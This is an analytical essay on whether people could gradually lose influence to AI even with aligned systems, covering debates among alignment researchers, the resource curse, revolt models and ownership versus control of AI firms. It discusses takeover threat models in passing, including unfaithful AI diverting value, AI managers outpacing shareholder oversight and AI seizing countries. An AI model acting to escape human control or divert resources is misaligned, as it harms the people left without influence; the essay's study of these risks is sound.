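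Another participant objected that British kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later monarchs gave way more peacefully, with those precedents in mind. The objection is fair, because this history doesn't show that well-advised rulers lose power by accident. It does show that a title can long outlast the power that came with it, which is a good reason not to assume that legal ownership of an AI company guarantees control of it.

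In his reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit also posed a dilemma about AI in government. If the AI serves the United States government as a whole, officials will end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves particular people, such as the president, the country stops being a republic and becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that the AI was becoming loyal to the state rather than to them, and correct it.

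Officials might well anticipate the dilemma, but it is still a serious problem for any plan that relies on faithfulness to a principal, because a government is not one person. Legislators could require the AI to obey the law and give several branches of government the right to overrule it, much as they do with a civil service. That would be an institutional choice, and it would work only if the people in those branches understood what they were overruling.

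Giving up control can also be in a leader's self-interest. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might accept a century of wealth and power, after which his AI would take full control of his domain. If enough leaders accept such deals, those who care about the more distant future have to make similar deals or lose their position. Davidson replied that a leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented his interests. That works only if choosing a faithful AI puts him at no disadvantage, so the reply depends on the first premise.

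### Whether people with faithful AI could keep up

Krueger illustrates his main objection with a contest between two teams of people and AI, both initially run by the people. Each team decides whether its people should stay in charge for the next week, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for as much power as possible while ensuring that its people stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive but that its people will no longer be in charge.

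Greenblatt would have Team B's people instead ask their AI to make them, personally, as powerful as it can. The AI could then follow the same strategy as Team A's AI and defer to its people only on how to use the resources in the long run. The remaining cost would be keeping them alive. He estimates that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1 percent of world output today, and the share would shrink as the economy grew. He also questions why only one team should survive.

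This is a good answer where people can leave the work to AI and collect the proceeds later. It is less convincing where the advantage comes from giving up the ability to change course. A government that cannot recall its AI-run army can make a more credible threat than one whose ministers might lose their nerve. Keeping human control then puts a government at a disadvantage, however faithfully its AI serves it.

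Christiano acknowledged some limits to his assumption, including that people care about many things besides long-term influence. Suppose an unfaithful AI starts with 1 percent of the world's resources and people have the other 99 percent. If the AI invests everything in future influence and people invest only a tenth of what they have, the AI invests 1 percent of the world's resources and people invest 9.9 percent, so the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss that people could survive, and perhaps reverse by taxing savers.

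A critic of the assumption argued that an AI with a fixed goal can pursue it without interruption, while a faithful AI has to respect its user's present wishes, including mistaken ones. Some strategies may be so complex that the user cannot understand them and will not approve them. People would then be unable to copy the strategies that matter most.

A defender of the technical account can answer that some people will listen to their AI even if most don't. If only one person in a hundred does, humanity might lose 99 percent of the influence it could have had, but not all of it. Byrnes pointed out that this argument works for investing money but fails for problems that require nearly everyone's cooperation. If half the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against reckless development and the other half think treaties are stupid, the race continues. In his example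 from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, half the officials might ask their AI how to avoid outlawing tests for the virus, but if the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law without embarrassment, testing may well remain illegal.

Duvenaud conceded more to Greenblatt than his co-authors did. He agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, because a faithful AI would look for ways to help its principal escape destructive competition. He thinks the outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they could foresee a bad outcome and still fail to avoid it.

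Duvenaud later asked whether collective problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race all had AI diplomats, the diplomats might find a settlement that people had missed, or they might compete to be the first to make an irreversible threat. They would also have to trust each other. Davidson notes that to verify a rival's AI, a country's own AI might have to inspect all of the rival AI's training data and code, and the rival may refuse for fear of espionage. None of the participants offered evidence about how this would turn out, and it may be the most important unknown in the exchange.

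### What "aligned" means

The word "aligned" causes part of the disagreement. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Christiano defined an "intent aligned" system as one that is trying to do what you want. The definition doesn't specify who "you" are, or whether it means what you want now or what you would want after careful thought.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit said he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks this could happen without power simply passing to a few people. He agreed that his scenario would require AI to fall short of a more ambitious standard, which is doing what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

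Davidson said he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI even under the modest standard, so the dispute isn't only about words. But the strength of the argument depends on the standard. Under the ambitious standard, safety follows almost by definition, since people who had thought carefully would presumably not want to lose all influence. The claim that alignment takes few resources then becomes far harder to believe, because the AI would have to work out what billions of people would want on reflection. Under the modest standard, that claim is plausible, but safety no longer follows. Anyone who defends the technical account has to use the same standard in all five premises.

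Kulveit also doubts that today's AI systems are aligned to individuals, and says that nobody seriously tries to make them so. A commercial assistant follows rules that its developer wrote, and a company that builds a product on it can add more. If a customer asks such an assistant how to switch to a competitor, she and the company may want different answers. Evidence that assistants have become more obedient therefore does little to show whether they would defend a user's influence against the firms that supply them.

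In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt recognizes this gap and proposes using regulation or a strong norm to make AI companies open their models to deep customization by outsiders. Other businesses could then retrain the models and compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. For greater security, companies might have to deposit their models with trusted third parties. Separate rules would still block help with biological weapons.

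The proposal makes the technical account more credible but less purely technical, because it combines a design remedy (loyalty to the user) with an institutional one (a law that forces a company to let others redesign its product). The design remedy may depend on the law, since a company that profits when its assistant is loyal to the company has little reason to open its models voluntarily.

### Whether handing over decisions is bad

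Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues too readily treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better in all three respects. He compares keeping humans in control of important decisions once such AI exists to letting a ten-year-old make them. If the AI pursues what people want more effectively than they can, handing decisions to it might increase their control over what happens to them.

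Duvenaud expects many people to see it that way. He told 80,000 Hours that putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would one day look as irresponsible as letting a visiting child do it. He sees this as part of the danger, because people could be excluded from everything important without anyone being hostile to them. But if AI surgeons are that much safer, patients also have a very good reason to choose them.

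Whether people lose influence by delegating depends largely on whether they can reverse the delegation. Someone who gives her solicitor power of attorney has not lost control of her affairs if she can find out what he is doing, revoke the document and have a court enforce the revocation. If she no longer understands her finances, or no court will hear her, she has lost control even if he manages her money well. The same is true of AI, so Davidson is right that delegation alone isn't disempowerment. Structural disempowerment requires a lasting loss of influence, and a government that can replace its AI advisers next month has not lost its influence in that way.

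Good results can make it harder to reverse a decision to let AI manage something. After twenty years of excellent AI management, few people may still know how to run a power grid, and having them practice would mean worse service in the meantime. An AI that serves people's long-term interests might recommend the practice anyway, but one that gives them what they ask for probably wouldn't.

### Which people the argument protects

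If all five premises are true, the people who keep control are those who already have something to defend, such as shares in an AI company or a powerful office. The argument is a reason to expect them to notice and respond to threats to their position, but not to share that position with others. Greenblatt acknowledges this, and told another participant in the exchange that the typical person should not find his view reassuring.

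*The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* argues that most of the problem would disappear if every person had a competitive AI representative early enough. The representative could invest the person's savings, pursue their interests directly, and warn them when voters were about to lose control of a democracy.

One reader of his post asked why a citizen with a single modest model would fare well against a government running tens of thousands of better ones. Another thought the representatives would arrive too early or too late. While AI still needs skilled direction, he argued, the legal departments of large companies will use it better than ordinary people can, and once it no longer does, ordinary people will already have lost the value of their work. He also asked who would pay to run a loyal system for people with no income, and what it could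 offer when negotiating for a worker whom robots had replaced.

A third reader replied that the powerful are not a single bloc. Parties, companies and officials compete, and some of them will want allies among the public. This weakens the objections but does not answer the question about bargaining power, because a representative can only help someone use the influence she already has. Duvenaud compared the situation to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a growing city, some of whom have honest human advocates. The advocates see what is happening, but become a small and weak constituency. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then go broke paying rent.

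Greenblatt's remedy therefore depends on timing. A worker whose employer still needs her could use good advice to win lasting legal rights or a share of ownership. The same advice would help her much less ten years after her job had disappeared, unless her vote still counted.

Davidson concludes that power concentration is more likely than all humans losing power despite solved alignment. He roughly estimates that the latter is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. This estimate is a personal judgement without a model or data behind it, and he wrote the notes after a couple of days' work.

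He also tried to argue the opposite case, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and users come to prefer AI that plays down the risks. People who want to compete must use systems that give them a little of what they want but divert more than 99 percent of the value to worthless ends. These systems are unfaithful but don't seek power. He thought the story could be coherent even with alignment solved, if companies could make truthful AI but chose not to. He still considered it less likely than the alternatives, partly because he expected power to be held by a smaller group of people, who would find it easier to agree.

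Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence without a coup or any plan to exclude them. The owners of capital and the people who control AI would only have to let competition continue. He thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is more reassuring for the owners than for everyone else, because everyone else's ability to respond would shrink during that time.

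## Whether states and firms neglect people they no longer need

If faithful AI mainly protects people who already have power, everyone else needs those people to have some reason to share. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine argue that this reason will soon disappear, even if every AI system obeys its owner.

Drago and Laine start by explaining why powerful actors (states, companies and other large organizations) look after ordinary people today. People bring in money as taxpayers and employees, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools and keeps its courts honest partly because educated people with secure property earn more and pay more tax. Companies treat staff well if they can't easily replace them. Drago and Laine give the example of Silicon Valley, where employers have done their workers' laundry because losing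 a programmer to a rival can be expensive.

Drago and Laine then suppose that AI does most work, including that of soldiers and civil servants, better and more cheaply than people. Governments would get their revenue by taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI. Those firms could trade land, energy and computing power with one another, so they would hardly need ordinary customers. Pupils' later taxes would no longer cover the cost of their schooling. Their last premise is that states compete, so one that taxes its AI companies to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. If all this is right, governments and companies stop investing in people, and people without wages have little to bargain with.

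Drago and Laine doubt the common reply that some jobs are safe because customers want a human being. They accept that most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher, but argue that the parents would have lost their incomes and the state would have lost its reason to fund the school.

Their conclusion combines the claim that powerful actors will stop providing for people with the claim that people will be unable to make them continue. These claims need different evidence. The second could be true without the first, as in the earlier thought experiment, where generous owners provided for people who could not have forced them to.

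### Taxes, war and the threat of revolt

In Tilly's account, rulers needed their subjects for taxes as well as for work and military service. People who had money could hide it or refuse to pay, so kings at war often had to bargain with them. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites Tilly among the scholars behind the view that taxation led people in early modern England and France to demand representation. It also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little evidence of this effect in that region. Heavy taxes there provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy. People who pay taxes can withhold them, but they still have to organize and ask for something in return.

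The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson put more weight on revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Handing out money would not have been enough, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. Extending the vote committed them to keep redistributing, because it changed who would make later decisions.

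Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* develops this into a formal model. In its simplest form, an elite receives a share θ of national income and the citizens receive the rest. A revolt always succeeds but destroys a share r, and the citizens divide what is left. They are better off revolting if

1 − r > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > r.

People revolt when the elite's share of income, θ, exceeds the share that a revolt would destroy, r. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving up at least θ − r of total income.

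Suppose, for simplicity, that national income is fixed at 100. The elite receives 60, and a revolt would destroy 40. The citizens have 40 now and would have 60 after a revolt, so the elite must hand over 20 to keep the peace. Now suppose machines take over production, which raises the elite's share to 90. Machines then take over policing too, so a successful revolt would destroy 95.

| | Elite's share | Destroyed by a revolt | Smallest concession | Citizens end up with |
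|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People do the work and the policing** | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Machines do only the work** | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| **Machines do only the policing** | 60 | 95 | 0 | 40 |
| **Machines do both** | 90 | 95 | 0 | 10 |

Automated production alone doesn't hurt the citizens here. They earn much less, but they also have much more to gain from a revolt, so the elite has to pay them more. Automated policing does hurt them, because it removes the threat of revolt that made the elite pay. Automated production also gives the elite a much stronger reason to automate policing, because it raises the cost of keeping the peace from 20 to 50.

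Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that the model ignores the collective action problem. Someone who stays at home shares in the gains if the revolt succeeds and avoids the danger if it fails, so people may not revolt even when all of them would benefit. Elites may then be able to concede less than the table suggests. A larger elite share gives citizens more reason to demand democracy, but also gives the elite more reason to resist it. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, report that attempts to link inequality to types of government have produced mixed results. The arithmetic helps show which change removes people's leverage, but it can't predict when a particular government will give way.

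### Why rulers have needed so many people

Policing matters so much in this example because no ruler has ever governed alone. The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Someone who is strong in one is often weak in the others. A billionaire can't command a regiment, and a general may be unable to win an election. People can convert one kind of power into another, for instance by paying for a political campaign, but they usually need other people's cooperation to do so.

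Each source of power has depended on large numbers of people. Military power has needed soldiers who will fire when told to. Political power has needed officials to carry out decisions, and officials can delay an order or leak it to a newspaper. Owners have needed workers to turn their capital into economic power. Ideological power, the ability to shape what people believe, has needed preachers, teachers and journalists willing to repeat the message.

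This dependence makes it hard to seize power. An officer who hears of a planned coup will be reluctant to join unless he expects enough others to join too, because he could be killed for backing a failed coup. The plotters therefore have to convince many people at once without being caught. A president who wants to cancel an election has a similar problem with her police and civil service. With AI agents that obey whoever controls them, she would no longer have to win over thousands of people who could refuse.

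AI could weaken all four checks, though probably not at the same speed. Software can replace a tax inspector or write propaganda well before robots can patrol a city. During that period, soldiers could still refuse orders even if nobody needed office workers. People may lose economic leverage early because companies adopt cheaper methods quickly and face fewer rules than armies do. Those people might still have time to use their votes.

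Single-single alignment makes this problem worse for most people. The more reliably a police robot obeys its commander, the less protection a citizen has from a commander who breaks the law. Developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders or require approval from several independent officials. This design remedy would restore a check that used to come from rulers needing people to carry out their orders, but a ruler who disliked the check would have a strong reason to remove it. The claim that people could lose their bargaining power "even if every system obeys its owner" is therefore too weak, because obedience would help cause that loss.

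### What oil did to governments

No country has yet managed without its people's work. Drago and Laine therefore look at rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Many of these countries have grown more slowly and had worse governments than their neighbours, a pattern known as the resource curse. Like advanced AI, oil needs a lot of capital and few workers, and it gives the state income that doesn't come from ordinary people's work.

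Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. The effect was larger in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, his estimates imply a loss of 0.93 points if income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

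Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other crops did not. This supports the comparison with AI, because farming employs many people and provides less revenue that the state can easily collect. Ross also tested several explanations for oil's effect. Governments with oil might buy off their citizens with low taxes and high spending, or pay for more repression. Oil wealth might also fail to produce the educated, specialized workforce that pushed for democracy elsewhere. The apparent effect of oil fell by 17 percent when he added taxes to the analysis, by 7 percent when he added government spending, and by 6 percent when he added military spending. These results fit the theory, but they leave most of the effect unexplained.

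The study also had a serious weakness, which Ross reported in a footnote. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. This kind of comparison removes lasting differences between countries, such as culture or colonial history, so those differences, rather than oil, may explain why oil states were undemocratic.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in 2011, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. They plotted the histories of 53 resource-reliant countries, and only eight showed the pattern expected under a resource curse. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

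Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil, since no country produced economically significant amounts before 1918. They also objected that the graphs had no comparison group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil changed much more.

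Oil producers became less likely than other countries to turn democratic only after about 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries without oil had a 1.67 percent chance of becoming democratic in a given year, and oil producers had a 1.74 percent chance. From 1981 to 2002, the figures were 3.70 percent and 1.56 percent. At those later rates, a country's chance of becoming democratic over 22 years would be about 56 percent without oil and 29 percent with it. Andersen and Ross also found the change when they compared countries with themselves over time, which answers the objection that had undermined the earlier result.

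Andersen and Ross explain the timing by who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts and seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Dictators with this income could resist the wave of democratization that reached much of the world in the 1980s and 1990s. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove this explanation because good data on nationalization are lacking. Much else also changed in the 1970s, including the price of oil.

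If oil income protects dictators, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries in which production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. Some of that change reflects the general trend of the period, but after 15 years the countries' democracy scores were still about 9 percentage points higher relative to that trend. Government revenue fell after the peak, while pro-democracy protests increased and elections became more competitive, roughly as the theory predicts.

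The oil evidence supports a modest version of the intelligence curse. Income that doesn't depend on citizens seems to help dictators stay in power, though not everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. More cross-country statistics may not settle the question. Ross later wrote in *Politics of the resource curse* that researchers had used the large datasets up to, and perhaps beyond, the point of diminishing returns.

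Comparing AI to oil is too optimistic for two reasons. An oil state still needs officials and guards, and its oil eventually runs out. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace the officials and guards too, and to keep improving. If they are right, there may be no equivalent of the recovery that Andersen and colleagues found after oil production peaked.

### What the timing implies for public ownership

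If Andersen and Ross are right, the curse began when the public took ownership of the oil, at least on paper. This is a problem for proposals to prevent disempowerment by nationalizing AI companies, which Schneier and Sanders support under certain conditions. National oil companies gave rulers more money, more control over who received it, and easier ways to hide payments to supporters. State companies now control about 90 percent of the world's oil and gas reserves, according to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources*. Many of the citizens who nominally own these companies have no say in how they are run.

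But the finding isn't a reason to leave the income with private companies. Before the 1970s, most oil profits went to foreign shareholders, who were no more answerable to the people of the oil-producing countries. Andersen and Ross find little to admire in how those companies behaved. If private firms kept nearly all the income from AI, the state might come to depend on them instead of on its citizens.

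Taxing AI companies heavily would free the government from depending on its citizens in much the same way as owning the companies would. It matters more whether anyone outside the government can control the money. A legislature with real power over the budget can do this, and a rule requiring direct payments to residents, like Alaska's for part of its oil wealth, can do it to some extent.

Andersen and Ross cite studies which found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democracies. On that evidence, nationalizing AI would be more dangerous in China than in the United States. This offers Americans only limited reassurance, because the democracies in those studies still depended on their citizens' work when the oil money arrived.

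### Norway and Botswana

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine credit its government but doubt that other countries can copy it. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who warns that countries at a different political and economic stage may have trouble following its example.

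Botswana shows that a country can stay democratic after large mineral revenues begin even if it wasn't rich beforehand. It was very poor at independence in 1966, and by 1995 its non-fuel mineral exports were worth 35 percent of its economy, the highest share in Ross's list. It has held competitive elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout that period. As in Norway, elected institutions were already in place when the large mineral revenues began.

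Both cases count against the idea that unearned income makes neglect inevitable. They also suggest that a country should build strong institutions before the income from AI arrives. But neither country tests the harder part of Drago and Laine's argument. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and most of the rest comes from people and businesses in the ordinary economy. Its police and soldiers are Norwegians who can refuse orders. Norway shows that voters can control a large unearned income while the state still needs them, but nobody knows whether they could still do so if it stopped needing them.

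### People who already do no work

Rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work and will not return to it. This seems to contradict the claim that governments invest only in people who bring in money. But Drago and Laine also say that governments care about people who affect their hold on power, and pensioners vote. The example of pensioners suggests that people can keep a lot of influence without working, as long as elections decide who governs.

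Spending on children is a weak test of whether states neglect people they don't need. Children can't vote, but their parents can, and the state can expect to tax the children later. A better test is a child with a severe, incurable disability who will never work or vote. Many governments pay for such a child's care even though they can't expect a financial return, so either voters or officials sympathize with the child. Simple self-interest therefore doesn't explain all public spending.

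Pensioners and others who don't work have always lived alongside people whom the state did need. A pensioner's children pay taxes, and so do neighbours who expect to be old themselves. If AI did all the work, everyone except the owners would be in the pensioner's position, and no large group of workers would be left to speak up for them. Pensions show that a society can support a minority that doesn't work, but not that a small group of owners would support everyone else.

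Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Slave owners depended on their slaves but gave them no rights. In Kuwait and Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work but have little political influence, while citizens receive generous benefits. People gain leverage from their work only if they can withhold it, which depends on law and organization. Drago and Laine's first premise is too simple, because being needed has helped people most where they were already free to refuse work.

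### Whether rulers might care anyway

Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from oil and gas between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

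The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This would explain Oman's welfare without crediting the sultan's good character. Drago and Laine expect this protection to fail because a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat. If Eibl and Hertog are right, Oman gives little reason to expect rulers to keep providing welfare once machines do the policing.

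A better reason for hope is that supporting people could become cheap. In the earlier example, the citizens earned 40 out of 100. If automation raised total income to 1,000 and left them earning nothing, the elite could restore the citizens' old income with 4 percent of the total. Even a fairly selfish elite might pay that to avoid trouble, or because its members have friends and relatives among the poor.

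Drago and Laine agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but argue that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit. They note that international tensions have risen in recent years even though the world is richer than ever. They also give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. In their view, states adopt whatever arrangement competes best, whether or not it is good for people.

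How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is. If a state spends 4 percent of its income on its citizens, the cost may hardly matter when its rivals are far behind or also spend something on their own citizens. As with the alignment tax, the cost would matter far more if it slowed growth every year. Drago and Laine give good reasons to expect some pressure towards neglect, but they don't show that it would be strong enough to end a small and popular expense.

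Their case that people would lose bargaining power is stronger. An elite that spends 4 percent on everyone else prevents absolute disempowerment, but the recipients can't make it spend 5 percent or stop its successors from spending nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning suggests that people would do better to demand a lasting say in government while soldiers, officials and workers can still refuse to cooperate.

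## Whether owning a share of AI gives people influence over it

People who can no longer bargain with their work might still have influence as owners. If all citizens held shares in the companies that run AI, they would receive part of the income even if nobody needed their labour, and they could vote on what the companies did. But the income and the votes come from separate rights. A cash-flow right entitles someone to income from an asset, while a control right allows them to decide how to use it. A child whose trustee manages her inheritance, for example, has a cash-flow right but no control right.

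The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that these rights had become separated in much of American big business. Large companies had sold shares to so many people that few owners held enough to affect how the company was run. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad owned less than 1 percent of it. Berle and Means studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking and judged that managers with little stock of their own controlled 44 percent of them, which together held 58 percent of the group's wealth.

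Small shareholders have little reason to resist a company's bad plan. Someone with 100 of a company's million shares bears the whole cost of investigating the plan but gets only a ten-thousandth of the benefit of stopping it. Selling her shares is usually easier and protects her savings, but if an AI company were changing how her country ran, she would still be affected after she sold.

### Who controls Anthropic

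Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, deliberately separated ownership from control, whereas nobody planned the separation that Berle and Means described. It filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, published in Fortune that month, described the structure. Public shareholders would receive their portion of any profits the company pays out, but would have almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees, who according to Anthropic include the economist Ben Bernanke, may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold that share through their own company.

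The founders do not need large stakes to hold a majority of the vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2 percent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If Amodei did so, his claim on the company's income would fall to about 0.4 percent, but the founders' special share would still carry 50.1 percent of the vote.

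If a national fund bought all the other shares on behalf of the citizens, it would receive practically all the income. But the founders could outvote it by 50.1 to 49.9 on most questions, and the trust would still choose most of the directors. The founders lose their special vote only if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

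There is a serious case for this arrangement. Schneier and Sanders blame market incentives for co-opting AI laboratories, and shareholders who cannot outvote the founders cannot force them to put profit first. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance. A translator whose employer replaces her with Claude has no vote in Anthropic and cannot sue it for neglecting the public benefit. The structure moves control from investors to a small group with a public duty. That group may make safer decisions than investors would, but the public gains no influence over it.

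### The argument that owners stay in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gives a reason to expect that people will keep their economic power. If AI does all the work, nobody earns wages, so all income goes to the people who own capital, such as land, factories and data centres. They may be worse investors than an AI, but they can have an AI invest for them. Competition does not change this, because an owner could tell her AI systems to earn as much as possible and never check on them. People as a whole would still receive all the income, as they do now. Greenblatt's point that shareholders will vote against any plan to take away their power seems to complete the argument.

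The premise about wages may be too strong. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht distinguishes between labour's share of income falling from 60 percent to 30 percent and falling to practically nothing. The larger fall requires machines that can perfectly replace people in every task, or capital that grows without limit relative to labour. He thinks the assumption behind the second possibility is extreme. If some jobs still need people, workers keep some income and leverage, and who owns the machines matters less.

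Davidson accepts that if wages do vanish, only a small fraction of people will own much capital. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* sets out an argument that this wealth gap could become permanent. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return. Someone who starts with $10,000 and someone who starts with $10 million may both become a hundred times richer, but the second will still have a thousand times as much as the first. Someone who starts with nothing will still have nothing, and can no longer catch up by working or founding a business.

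Even if Davidson is right, he has shown only that some people keep their wealth, as he concedes. To show that they also keep their influence, he must show that owners hold on to their share of a growing economy and that this share gives them control.

### Why owners might lose their share

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that owning capital will preserve human influence. He starts with the landed aristocrats, who owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution and also ran the government. They were ideally placed to finance the new factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries they had little or no importance.

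Millidge thinks this happened partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave steady returns, while factories were riskier but could earn far more. Most of the growth went to new firms. An aristocrat could not buy a share of them all, because many of the best firms did not exist yet, and others expanded using their own profits and never needed his money. Investors have a similar problem today, because an index fund, which buys a little of every large listed company, misses most start-ups.

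Landowners also struggled to charge new businesses as much as the land was worth to those businesses. Suppose a field yields 10 pounds a year above the farmer's costs. The landlord knows this from long experience, so he charges nearly 10 pounds in rent and the farmer saves almost nothing. A manufacturer could earn 100 pounds on the same field, but the landlord knows little about manufacturing and has to compete with other landlords, so he might charge only 15. The manufacturer would then have 85 pounds left to invest. Millidge expects that AI-run businesses will similarly keep some value that would otherwise go to their human investors, because the investors will not understand how much the businesses could afford to pay.

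Small losses add up. If newcomers take a fraction q of the economy in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

In Millidge's example, the original owners lose 1 percent of their share in each round, which would halve it after 69 rounds. That loss is not very alarming, because if the economy doubled in each round, it would by then be more than a hundred billion billion times its present size. But he guesses that newcomers already take more than half of new value. If the original owners lost 50 percent of their share in each round, they would have less than 1 percent of it left after seven rounds.

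The newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were people, though, so what landowners lost went to manufacturers, and humanity as a whole lost nothing. Millidge's history is therefore good evidence that today's rich may not keep their position. It is evidence of a threat to people in general only if AI systems can keep and reinvest what they earn.

A reply to the forum version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objects that aristocrats were individuals with no common interest in keeping everyone else out of power, and that many of them profited from industry or became industrialists themselves. This makes their decline look less like a defeat. It also suggests that owners may let their collective position weaken as long as each of them is doing well.

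Some people welcome the comparison. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses it to illustrate how people and AI might share power peacefully. Millidge agrees that people might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He also expects their political power to outlast their economic power. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

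Millidge's last argument, about control, is the strongest because it applies even if owners lose none of their wealth. Managers know their company far better than investors who own small pieces of many companies. That gap will be much wider if the managers are AI systems that think faster than any shareholder and run businesses in industries that barely existed a year earlier. Millidge suspects the loss of control could become irreversible while people still own nearly everything. A faithful AI manager would narrow the gap by telling shareholders what they needed to know, and it would carry out their votes. Ownership would then give people influence only because the AI was designed well.

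### Kings who kept their titles

The British king, whom Kulveit uses as a comparison, is a more extreme case of the same problem. The state still collects taxes in his name, but he does not control them. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that such kings had lost their power through rebellions. In the participant's equivalent for AI, systems would violently take over some countries and the rest would then surrender, which would be an AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of influence.

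Another participant offered an explanation that fits shareholders better. Medieval kings depended on powerful lords, who put up with a king because his court could settle their disputes without much bloodshed. Kings lost that justification when they began to rule without the lords. Shareholders are also useful, because they provide money. Once a company can pay for its own growth, it no longer needs their money, and they have to rely on the law to make it respect their rights.

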